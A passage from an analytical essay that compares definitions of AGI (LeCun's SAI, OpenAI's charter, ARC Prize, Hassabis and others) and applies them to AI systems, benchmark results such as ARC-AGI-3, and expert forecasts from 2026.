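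SAI as literally defined is not quite feasible. No system can exceed a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because people can already play it perfectly and perfect play never loses. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" in the definition would fix this.

SAI is more consistent because Goldfeder and colleagues never call it general. They are less consistent about human abilities. They argue that human performance is the wrong anchor for benchmarks, but testing whether a system exceeds humans at a task requires measuring how well humans do it. The phrase "any task humans can do" also makes human abilities the minimum range.

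The range of tasks also changes within the paper. In the abstract, SAI can learn to exceed humans at anything "important" that we can do, but the formal definition covers any human task. People can do many things that few would call important, such as balancing spoons on their noses, so the difference could be large.

Goldfeder and colleagues have the most trouble with their third criterion, that progress must be measurable. They include only non-human tasks that have "utility", to exclude endless useless ones, but they say they have not yet defined the word precisely. They mention economic value and agreement in society as options and leave the choice to others. If utility meant economic value, SAI would have much of the vagueness they criticized in OpenAI's wording.

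They also reject checklists of skills, because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited. But testers must choose tasks to measure how fast a system learns, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose one system learns a typical card game in 1 hour and a typical laboratory procedure in 20, while another takes 10 hours for the card game and 5 for the procedure. If the two kinds of task count equally, the averages are 10.5 and 7.5 hours, so the second system is faster. If card games make up 90% of the test, the averages are 2.9 and 9.5 hours, and the first is more than three times as fast.

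In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) warns that definitions based on learning efficiency risk measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle, and that whoever writes the benchmark controls which tasks count. Chollet does have a set of tasks, the ARC puzzles, which he presented in a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, as a way to measure how well systems infer rules, explore unfamiliar environments and learn skills efficiently. Goldfeder and colleagues could adopt these puzzles or choose other tasks, but without an agreed set, two laboratories could each claim to have the faster learner.

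Goldfeder and colleagues also give no minimum speed, so a system that needed a century to learn each task would satisfy their formal definition, although it would have little practical use. ARC Prize requires AGI to match the learning efficiency of humans, but Goldfeder and colleagues rejected human benchmarks, so they would need another way to set a minimum.

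## How each definition scores the AI systems of 2026

By December 2026, a mathematician working with an LLM had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the best models could learn unfamiliar computer games in fewer moves than people typically need. But robots still struggled with ordinary housework. Some people concluded from the year's results that AGI had arrived. Whether they are right depends on the definition of AGI, and Hassabis's and LeCun's definitions emphasize different abilities.

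### OpenAI's claim for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the LLM GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that he emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person does, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. He also said that AGI had come piece by piece, not in the one big moment he had once expected.

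OpenAI's charter sets a more definite standard, requiring AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The launch figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* do not show whether Astra meets it, because OpenAI gave no human scores for comparison. The model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the company's chosen tests of professional work, and 59.3% on a computer-use test called Agents' Last Exam, both better than its predecessor's scores.

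Astra's results were less impressive in independent tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Astra the same score on its general index as the model it replaced, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra did better on long office tasks but worse on a test that weights tasks by their economic importance.

Much paid work is also physical. Astra cannot lay bricks or lift a patient out of bed, so whether it could ever satisfy the charter without a body depends on how work is measured. Office jobs make up a larger share of wages than of hours because they tend to pay better. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. She also criticised another of OpenAI's definitions, "AI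 systems that are generally smarter than humans", for not specifying which humans the systems must surpass, or at what.

Shortly before the launch, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he added that it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

The term once mattered to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate backer. Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's models, but the original terms excluded AGI and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached it. Microsoft could therefore have lost access to the most valuable models if the board declared AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, which OpenAI would pass once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. This is easier to check than the charter's wording, but it makes AGI depend on prices. If a rival started selling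 an equally good model at half the price, OpenAI would be further from AGI even though its own model was no worse.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. The panel's confirmation of AGI would still end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. A further agreement in April 2026 fixed those payments to run until 2030, regardless of technological progress, and made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. Under these terms Brockman could welcome the AGI era without costing Microsoft anything, and OpenAI offered Astra through Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's. The two companies had reduced the amount of money that depended on the definition of AGI without finding a good one.

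### A test of learning

OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the puzzle tests that ARC Prize developed from Chollet's work. The score is relevant to the dispute because the test measures how efficiently a system learns something new, which is close to what LeCun and his co-authors want to measure.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, describes 135 small computer games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours, and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key, clicking on a cell or undoing the last move. The player has to explore, work out the rules and what the keys do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

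The designers tried to make earlier knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and do not rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game also has to differ from the others. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions.

To score each level, testers divide the number of actions a human typically takes by the number the system takes, then square the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and credit for taking fewer actions than the human baseline is capped.

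Suppose a game has five levels, weighted 1 to 5, and the human baseline on each is 20 actions. A system finishes the first level in 20 actions, the second in 40 and the third in 25, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 64%, 0% and 0%, so its score for the game is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 64) ÷ 15, or 22.8%.

When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. The designers stressed that humans could solve all of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. The human baseline for each level also excludes everyone who failed to finish it. An ordinary person would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score at 48%.

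### Why Astra got two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a second score of 62.7% for the same model. The difference comes from the "harness", the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it remembers between moves.

ARC Prize's standard harness carries only the model's visible reply over to the next turn. Astra does much of its reasoning in hidden text, so after each move it loses any of that reasoning it didn't write into its reply. OpenAI's harness keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long.

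| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Oddly, in the standard column, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. One plausible explanation is that a model with hidden reasoning turned off reasons in its visible reply, which remains available to it.

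TNW's headline goes too far in crediting the harness and not the model. Some harnesses do include strategies that their developers, not the model, worked out. In ARC Prize's own trials, one hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, because the built-in strategy did not transfer. OpenAI's harness contains no such strategy. It only lets the model remember its own reasoning, as human players do, which makes it the fairer comparison with people.

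The standard harness is still useful for comparing different companies' models. TNW is right that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model scored under the standard harness. Astra's score under that harness was 62.7%, which is the proper figure to compare with 7.8% and still a very large improvement. According to The Decoder, Chollet had already accepted that companies might use different settings if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

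Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for a version of Google's Gemini 4 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The models differ more on the standard harness, where *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2% for Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for another version of Gemini 4, which had scored 97.5% with its maker's harness. The test therefore doesn't settle which model learns best, because OpenAI's model leads in the first set of scores and Fable in the second.

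### What the games show about adaptation speed

With OpenAI's harness and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's staff had thought that an AI might solve the games but would still need much more trial and error than people, and they now accept that they were wrong.

This is strong evidence that an LLM-based system can learn new rules from little experience, something both Hassabis and LeCun had listed as a weakness of such systems. It is also relevant to LeCun's claim that a pure LLM has no equivalent of a world model. Astra wrote itself compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. When another harness let it write programs, it built simulations of some games and checked their predictions against what happened. Such simulations fit LeCun's definition of a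 world model. He could reply that Astra is no longer a pure LLM, since OpenAI also trained it in other ways, or that a grid of coloured cells is easy to model.

The result is weaker evidence of speed as LeCun and his co-authors define it, because the test counts only actions in the game and lets a system think for as long as it likes between moves. A system can also cost far more than a human tester. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 to $18. Much of that pay was for turning up, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they do show that Astra was expensive to run even though it used few actions.

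Earlier training is harder to control for. Chollet's formula accounts for what a system already knew, but the test controls for this only by making the games unfamiliar. ARC Prize believes that developers trained leading models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in its first two tests. One version of Gemini correctly matched numbers to colours as those tests do, although its prompt mentioned neither the tests nor the matching. To prevent this, the designers made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, but developers could still make thousands of similar games to train on. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this for Astra, but it is hard to rule out.

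ARC Prize concluded that Astra was a major step but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its definition of AGI covers every skill that a human can acquire, including trades that take years to learn and whose goals change during that time. But its games count moves and have fixed rules and definite goals, and most take people only a few minutes.

Another gap is that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not require continual learning, which is on Hassabis's list of missing abilities. Astra's notes helped it within a game, but neither harness changes the model's parameters, so a system that has finished all 55 games is no better prepared for the next one than it was at the start. A person who had played that many would have picked up some habits.

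The games also provide a small test of the claim that specialized systems should beat general ones. In ARC Prize's competition for systems built for ARC-AGI-3, the best entry scored 72.56%, well below the general models running in their makers' harnesses. This is only mild evidence against LeCun and his co-authors, because the contestants had much less computing power and faced a different set of hidden games. But here too, a company that wanted the best result would have chosen the general model.

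### Mathematics and the demand for originality

Hassabis ranks posing a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis above solving one. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had posed in 1859. By Hassabis's standard, the proof was a lesser achievement than posing the conjecture.

The year's other famous results fit the same description. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked, for a given number of points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid produces slightly more such pairs than points, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better as the number of points grew. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026.

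The 1939 Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial rules that move every point in a space to a new position. Near each point, such a rule stretches or squeezes volumes by some factor. The conjecture was that if this factor is the same everywhere and not zero, other polynomials can always move the points back. By July 2026, mathematicians had used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao noted that it was extremely quick to check but unlikely to be found by brute force.

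Astra also improved on two known results about prime numbers. Mathematicians had recently shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are no more than 240 apart, and OpenAI announced that Astra had helped reduce that bound to 186. The second result, on unusually large gaps between primes, improved part of a formula that had stood for more than 80 years.

In all of these cases, people chose the question. Solving them meets neither of Hassabis's demands, which are for a conjecture that matters and a theory on the scale of general relativity. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, made a similar distinction after using Astra. He found that it worked faster than he could but did nothing he could not have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. According to Faisal, ARC Prize is planning its next test around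 what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas as well as applying known ones.

However, the line between solving and inventing is less clear than this suggests. In the 1830s, Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group to answer an old question about which equations have solutions that can be written using only arithmetic and roots. Groups later became central to algebra and physics. Finding a counterexample can also require invention, since somebody has to think of an object that experts had believed could not exist. If mathematicians go on to use ideas from the AI proofs of 2026 elsewhere, Hassabis will have to count the proofs as more than problem-solving, but it will probably take years to find out whether they do.

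In LeCun's framework, by contrast, mathematics, like chess, is hard mainly for people. It has exact symbols and steps that a computer can check, so a machine that excels at it is one of many that outperform people at something people find difficult. On this view, a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be more evidence that human intelligence is specialized.

LeCun's explanation has some merit, but it does not fit well with his view that real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. An open conjecture is a clear example of a new problem, because no solution could have been in the training text. The models had been trained on a great deal of other mathematics, but every mathematician who tried and failed had also studied a great deal of it. His explanation also works better for calculators than for LLMs. A calculator follows a method that a programmer gave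 it, while nobody could have given Fable a method for finding the Jacobian counterexample.

### The physical world

LeCun considers performance in the physical world the most important evidence. He has argued for years, and again in July 2026, that AI systems that pass exams and prove theorems still can't match a cat at dealing with the physical world. He asks where the domestic robots are, and why a car can't learn to drive in about twenty hours of practice, as a teenager does. He attributes the gap to the difference between text, which consists of a limited set of separate symbols, and data from cameras and other sensors, which are continuous and noisy, with most of the detail impossible to predict.

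ARC-AGI-3 illustrates his point because its designers deliberately removed these difficulties. Every cell has one of 16 colours, with no shadows or blur. Nothing moves until the player acts, whereas in a kitchen a pan can boil over while the robot is deciding what to do.

Taken literally, the claim about cars is out of date. By early 2026 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, was giving hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week in several American cities. But LeCun's point about learning still holds, because a learner driver in a strange town does better on adaptation speed. Waymo needed more than a decade of work and an enormous amount of driving data, and its cars operate in areas the company has prepared for.

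But the comparison with teenagers leaves out their earlier training. A seventeen-year-old has spent seventeen years watching objects move and avoiding collisions. Chollet's formula would count this as prior knowledge, which would make learning in twenty hours look much less impressive. LeCun could accept this point, since he thinks machines should acquire similar background knowledge before they learn particular skills.

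Home robots are much less advanced than robotaxis. When 1X opened orders for its $20,000 humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it said human operators would remotely guide the robot through chores it could not yet do on its own. Physical Intelligence's laundry-folding model was better at transferring its skills to a new machine, but its 80% success rate with T-shirts would be too low for fragile objects such as wine glasses.

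The systems also fail Hassabis's definition, because it includes physical intelligence. He and LeCun differ over how much the failure matters. Hassabis sees robotics as one of several gaps in systems that are otherwise advancing quickly. LeCun sees the failure as a sign that systems so good with symbols lack something basic. Both views fit the evidence of 2026 but lead to different predictions. If Hassabis is right, general models should get steadily better at controlling robots as developers extend them, while LeCun would expect them to stall in unfamiliar homes until somebody replaces the underlying method.

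### Whether AI passed the bar years ago

Some researchers think this standard is far too high. Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, and three colleagues from linguistics, computer science and philosophy argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that LLMs already have general intelligence. They pointed out that nobody expects a generally intelligent person to be perfect, know everything or equal Einstein, and saw no reason to demand this of machines. They also denied that general intelligence requires a working body, citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser.

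Hawking is a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence consists of moving about. His case is weaker against LeCun's objection that the systems do not understand the physical world, because Hawking grew up able-bodied and understood it well.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made the case even earlier, in a 2023 essay. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that they treat generality and ability as separate dimensions. On this view, the first LLMs were barely articulate but general, because users could ask them to do an open-ended range of things nobody had specifically trained them for. He thinks predicting text is a special task because doing it well requires knowledge of almost everything people write about.

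Musser notes that language does not work like this in people, who can lose the ability to speak through brain damage and still play chess or do mathematics. Human intelligence therefore doesn't depend on language, but an LLM's might, so the objection is not decisive. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, raises a more serious objection. He says a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet, and would learn more from less data than people do. Chollet uses the same standard of efficiency, and the LLMs of 2023 fell far short of it.

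Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra could not. He is very likely right, but a single such failure refutes the claim that Astra is AGI only under a definition like Hassabis's, which requires every human cognitive ability. Chen and his colleagues could agree with Walsh on this and keep their conclusion.

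Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition seems closest to the ordinary meaning of "general". However, it has little use as a milestone because it places AGI before most of the events that people wanted to predict with the term. Brockman's announcement names a particular model and month, but he did not say which definition he was using.

The table applies each definition to the best systems of late 2026.

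| Definition | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Met by 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues | Broad competence comparable to an ordinary person's | Met, if a body is unnecessary |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown, and doubtful while physical work counts |
| ARC Prize | Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a human | Met in short games with fixed rules, not shown elsewhere |
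| Burnell and colleagues | A profile across ten faculties, compared with adults | Unknown, since they published no scores for real systems |
| Hassabis | Every human cognitive ability, including original theories and physical skill | Not met |
| LeCun's SAI | Learning to exceed humans at any human task, and learning useful tasks beyond them | Not met in the physical world, and no agreed test |
| Legg and Hutter | None, because the measure is a scale with no pass mark | Nobody can calculate the score |

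## How each definition moves the forecasts

The best AI systems of late 2026 meet some definitions of AGI and fail others, so a date for AGI means little unless the forecaster says which definition they are using. Hassabis moved his dates earlier during 2026 while keeping essentially the same definition. LeCun has given fewer dates, and they refer to several different milestones.

### Hassabis's forecasts in 2026

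At Davos in January 2026, the journalist Zanny Minton Beddoes reminded Hassabis that a year earlier he had forecast a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade. He replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Kahn reports that he also put AGI "five to 10 years" away. The two statements are slightly inconsistent, because the five-to-10-year range starts in January 2031, just after the date by which he had given AGI a 50% chance.

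In February, Hassabis told a summit in India that AGI could arrive within five years, according to the investment site Finviz. *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*, an undated article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives his forecast as five to eight years. By April, he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years and considered computing power the main bottleneck, 澎湃新闻 reports.

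Hassabis gave his next forecast in a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published on 18 June with an automatic transcript. The transcript gives his date for AGI as "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year", which almost certainly means 2030, give or take a year. 澎湃新闻 reports this as "three to five years", with a margin of a year, which is close, since 2029 to 2031 was roughly three to five years off.

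In October, Hassabis told *WSJ Magazine* that he expected AGI in two to three years. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala quotes him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The magazine put his forecast from earlier in the year at three to five years, but Kanchwala notes that other outlets had reported longer ones.

| Month in 2026 | Forecast | In calendar dates |
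|---|---|---|
| January | 50% chance by the end of the decade | As likely as not by the end of 2030 |
| January | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| February | Possibly within five years | By early 2031 |
| April | Very good chance within five years | By April 2031 |
| June (published) | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Even if his expected dates had not changed, his January forecast of five to ten years would have become a little over four to nine years nine months later. But the middle of the range moved more than four years earlier, from mid-2033 to spring 2029. Measured from his other January statement, the change was less than two years, if he thinks AGI is as likely as not by the middle of the October range. Nobody can say exactly how far his view moved, because he attached no probability to that range.

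### Whether he lowered the bar

There is little sign that Hassabis reached earlier dates by loosening his definition of AGI. In October he still required every human cognitive ability, as he had in January. In September he, Legg and Manyika became the directors of the DeepMind Institute, a new platform for essays on AGI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the institute's launch essay sets the same standard.

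If anything, the wording used by Hassabis's company has become stricter. In April 2025 the company described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks" (Google, 2025), a much easier standard.

Hassabis may have dropped the athletic skill that he included in January. Neither InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) nor Kanchwala's report on the October interview mentions it, but this is weak evidence because short news reports leave out a lot.

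His dates therefore moved mainly because he became more optimistic about progress. At Stanford he said that AI agents had become useful in people's work that year, and that several developments he had expected later were coming together. According to the DeepMind Institute's launch essay, current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but those gaps should close soon.

澎湃新闻 suggests that the progress of Isomorphic Labs is another reason. The company reported in February that its drug-design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases. This would be a poor reason to expect AGI sooner, because a drug-design system can improve greatly without getting better at learning a new job or remembering last week's conversation.

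Hassabis also has a commercial interest in AGI seeming close, as do his competitors. He told the Stanford audience that some of his peers were "way too certain" and that a wish to raise money might explain some of what they said. His own forecast narrowed from a five-year range in January to a single year in October, even though he had spoken at Stanford of "huge uncertainty" about where AI was heading.

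### LeCun's forecasts

In his best-known forecast, LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that people who expected AGI within a year or two were "completely delusional". One year has now passed, and Brockman has declared that the AGI era has begun, but this refutes LeCun only if we accept a fairly low bar for AGI. Human-level AI, the milestone LeCun accepts, has not arrived.

On the same podcast, his most optimistic estimate was that something close to human intelligence, or perhaps a dog's, could exist within five to ten years if research on world models and planning went well over the next couple of years. But he thought it very likely that researchers would run into an obstacle nobody had yet seen and would need new concepts to get past it. In that case it might take twenty years or more. He had no doubt that it would happen eventually.

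This was consistent with his October 2024 prediction on X that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and possibly much longer.

The mention of a dog makes the forecast harder to use. A machine with a dog's understanding of the physical world would have much of what LeCun thinks current AI lacks, but few people would call it human-level. He may think the remaining steps would be comparatively easy, but anyone checking his forecast in 2035 would still need to know whether he meant dog-level or human-level intelligence.

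LeCun also predicted at Davos in January 2025 that something better would replace the existing LLM approach in three to five years, according to TechCrunch. That puts the change between 2028 and 2030. The new approach could replace LLMs without reaching human-level AI, and developers could also reach human-level AI by extending LLMs instead.

At the start of 2026, Hassabis's and LeCun's forecast dates were close. Hassabis's main forecast was five to ten years, which was also LeCun's optimistic case. They differed mostly over how likely progress was to stall. Hassabis thought one or two breakthroughs might be enough, while LeCun expected to need several and suspected that researchers had not yet identified them all. By October the gap was much wider, because Hassabis had changed his forecast and LeCun, judging by his remarks in July, had not.

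Neither man has given a date for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), and doing so would be hard because LeCun and his co-authors set no minimum speed of learning. Suppose the best system needs 1,000 hours to learn a typical trade, and that this time halves every year. The time would fall to 100 hours after 3.3 years and to 10 hours after 6.6. A forecaster who considered 100 hours fast enough would expect SAI more than three years before one who required 10, even if they agreed on the rate of improvement.

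### Minimal AGI and full AGI

Legg, who works in the same laboratory as Hassabis, distinguishes "minimal AGI" from full AGI, which would come later. Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI* summarises his minimal AGI as a system with the basic cognitive abilities that most people have. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI within a decade.

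A month later, Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Legg's date was for AI that matches ordinary people, while Hassabis's was for AI that matches everyone, including Einstein. The difference between their dates therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the laboratory's founders disagreed about how fast AI was advancing.

### An example with ten abilities

To see how large this effect can be, suppose that AGI requires ten abilities. Each is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the start of 2037, independently of the others.

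Ten random dates divide the ten-year period into eleven gaps. Each gap averages ten elevenths of a year, or about 0.91 years, so we should expect the first ability at about 2027.9. The sixth should arrive after six gaps, at about 2032.5, and the last after ten, at about 2036.1.

Someone who defines AGI as having at least six of the ten abilities would forecast mid-2032, while someone who requires all ten would forecast early 2036. Their forecasts differ by more than three and a half years even though they agree about when each ability is likely to arrive.

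The difference is even more striking in terms of probability.

| Start of | Chance that a given ability has arrived | Chance of at least six | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 5% | Less than 0.001% |
| 2032 | 50% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 2034 | 70% | 85% | 3% |
| 2036 | 90% | 99.8% | 35% |

At the start of 2034, one forecaster could say that AGI has probably arrived and the other that it almost certainly has not.

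Real abilities are unlikely to be independent. A better long-term memory would probably help a system to plan and to learn continually. At the extreme, a single breakthrough could deliver all ten abilities at once. If that breakthrough were equally likely to come at any time in the same ten years, the first, sixth and last abilities would all have the same expected date, the start of 2032, and the choice of definition would not change the forecast.

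Suppose there is a 50% chance that one breakthrough will deliver every ability and a 50% chance that the abilities will arrive independently. The expected date is then about 2032.2 for the sixth ability and about 2034.0 for the last. The last ability comes two years earlier than before while the sixth hardly moves, so the gap between "most" and "all" halves, from 3.6 years to 1.8. Someone who requires every ability therefore has much more reason to care whether they will arrive together than someone who requires only most of them.

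At Davos, Amodei said he expects models that are good at coding and AI research to help build their successors, which would speed up progress in other skills. He conceded that AI could not speed up some steps, such as chip manufacturing. Hassabis agreed that such a loop might speed things up, but said that mathematics and code are easier to automate because a computer can check the results. Testing a prediction in chemistry or physics may require an experiment, which takes longer. If Hassabis is right, scientific ability could arrive well after the ability to write software, and forecasts for definitions of AGI that include original science would have later dates.

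A single slow ability can delay the forecast for all ten abilities much more than the forecast for six. If skilled physical work arrives between 2035 and 2045 and the other nine abilities keep their original dates, the expected date for the sixth ability to arrive moves back by only about six months, to 2033.0. The expected date for all ten moves back by four years, to about 2040.1.

Whether a definition includes robotics can substantially change the forecast. The World Economic Forum's council on AGI uses a working definition limited to digital settings, so its milestone could arrive before robots can reliably handle a wine glass. Under Hassabis's January standard or LeCun's, the date depends heavily on progress in robotics, however quickly models improve at mathematics.

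### Legg and Hassabis after October

By the autumn, the difference between minimal and full AGI explained the two founders' dates less easily. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), relaying a *Financial Times* interview, reports that Legg still gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. Brockman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had both said that AGI had arrived, but Legg thought it was too early to say so.

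Hassabis's October range for the much higher bar runs from late 2028 to late 2029. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028 and Hassabis were also right, AI would go from matching most people to matching the greatest scientists and artists in about a year. This could happen if the missing abilities arrived almost together, or if minimal AGI greatly accelerated research. But Legg thinks it as likely as not that even minimal AGI will arrive after 2028, which would leave little or no time to reach the higher bar by late 2029. The simplest explanation for the mismatch is that Hassabis has become more optimistic than Legg.

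In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg gave a 50% chance of "human-level machine intelligence" by 2028. He still gives that date, but now for an easier milestone. He may have kept the same date for fifteen years because his forecast was very well judged, but the easier milestone may also have helped, so his consistency doesn't necessarily show that he is right.

### What surveys of forecasters show

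Surveys can test the effect of wording on many people at once. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for forecasts for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined answers to one question gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers to another gave a 50% chance that, by 2116, machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

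Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but such a large difference between two groups in the same survey must come mostly from the wording. People probably imagined short, separate pieces of work when they read "task", and a surgeon's or a teacher's whole career when they read "occupation".

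The date for tasks was also thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey, which gave 2060. The 2023 results are now useful mainly as history, because the researchers answered long before AI systems began proving famous conjectures. But the effect of the wording is still a reason for caution about any AGI forecast.

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published a more recent panel's forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel estimated when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting other events) expected it in 2047.

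Hassabis's dates are about twenty years earlier than the panel's, and the definitions cannot explain the difference. The panel's milestone excludes physical work and requires a machine to beat nine out of ten professionals, while Hassabis's definition requires it to equal Einstein. A system that met his definition should therefore pass the panel's test easily. If he and the panel agreed about progress, the panel's date would be earlier than his.

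The comparison is imperfect because the institute polled its panel in April and May, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and some members would probably give earlier dates now. But Hassabis was already talking in April of a very good chance within five years. The panel's medians would be later still if its members had not assumed that the milestone comes this century, which sets aside the possibility that it comes later or never.

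It is hard to know whom to believe. Hassabis sees unreleased models and knows what his researchers are working on, but he also leads people whose stated goal is AGI. The superforecasters have less information and less reason to favour one answer, though a good record of forecasting elections and wars may not help them much with a technology that has no close precedent. The two-decade gap between these forecasts reflects a real disagreement about AI, which makes it more interesting than the gap between Legg and Hassabis in January.

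### What a comparable forecast has to state

Hassabis and Amodei have both given forecasts of two to three years, but the forecasts mean different things. Kanchwala cites a comparison between Hassabis's forecast and Amodei's January 2025 prediction that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. Amodei's prediction was for 2027 or early 2028, and "almost all" is a much lower bar than "all".

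Forecasters could avoid most of this confusion by stating five things:

- the tasks, including whether physical work counts and whether a system must do most of them or all
- the people it has to match, who might be average adults, experienced professionals or the best in history
- the resources it can use, such as time, money, tools and examples to learn from
- the probability attached to the date
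- the test that will settle whether the forecast came true

The resources a system may use are the easiest part of a definition to overlook. Grace and colleagues asked about machines that work more cheaply than people, while Hassabis sets no limit on cost. A system that did an accountant's job perfectly at ten times the salary could count towards his definition but not theirs. The software around a model also matters, as Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

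The probability attached to a forecast can shift its date as much as the definition does. In the model with ten abilities, any one of them has a 10% chance of arriving by the start of 2028 and a 90% chance by the start of 2036. Two people with identical views could therefore name dates eight years apart if one gives the 10% date and the other the 90% date. Hassabis's "very good chance" in April and his 50% in January may also be different probabilities. If "very good" means 80%, he had already become considerably more optimistic by April, even though he gave about the same year both times.

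A test is necessary because people who agree on a definition can still disagree about whether a system meets it. Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was unclear whether Astra met OpenAI's standard, and that he thought it did not. Without a test chosen in advance, a forecaster can always decide afterwards that the milestone was or was not reached.

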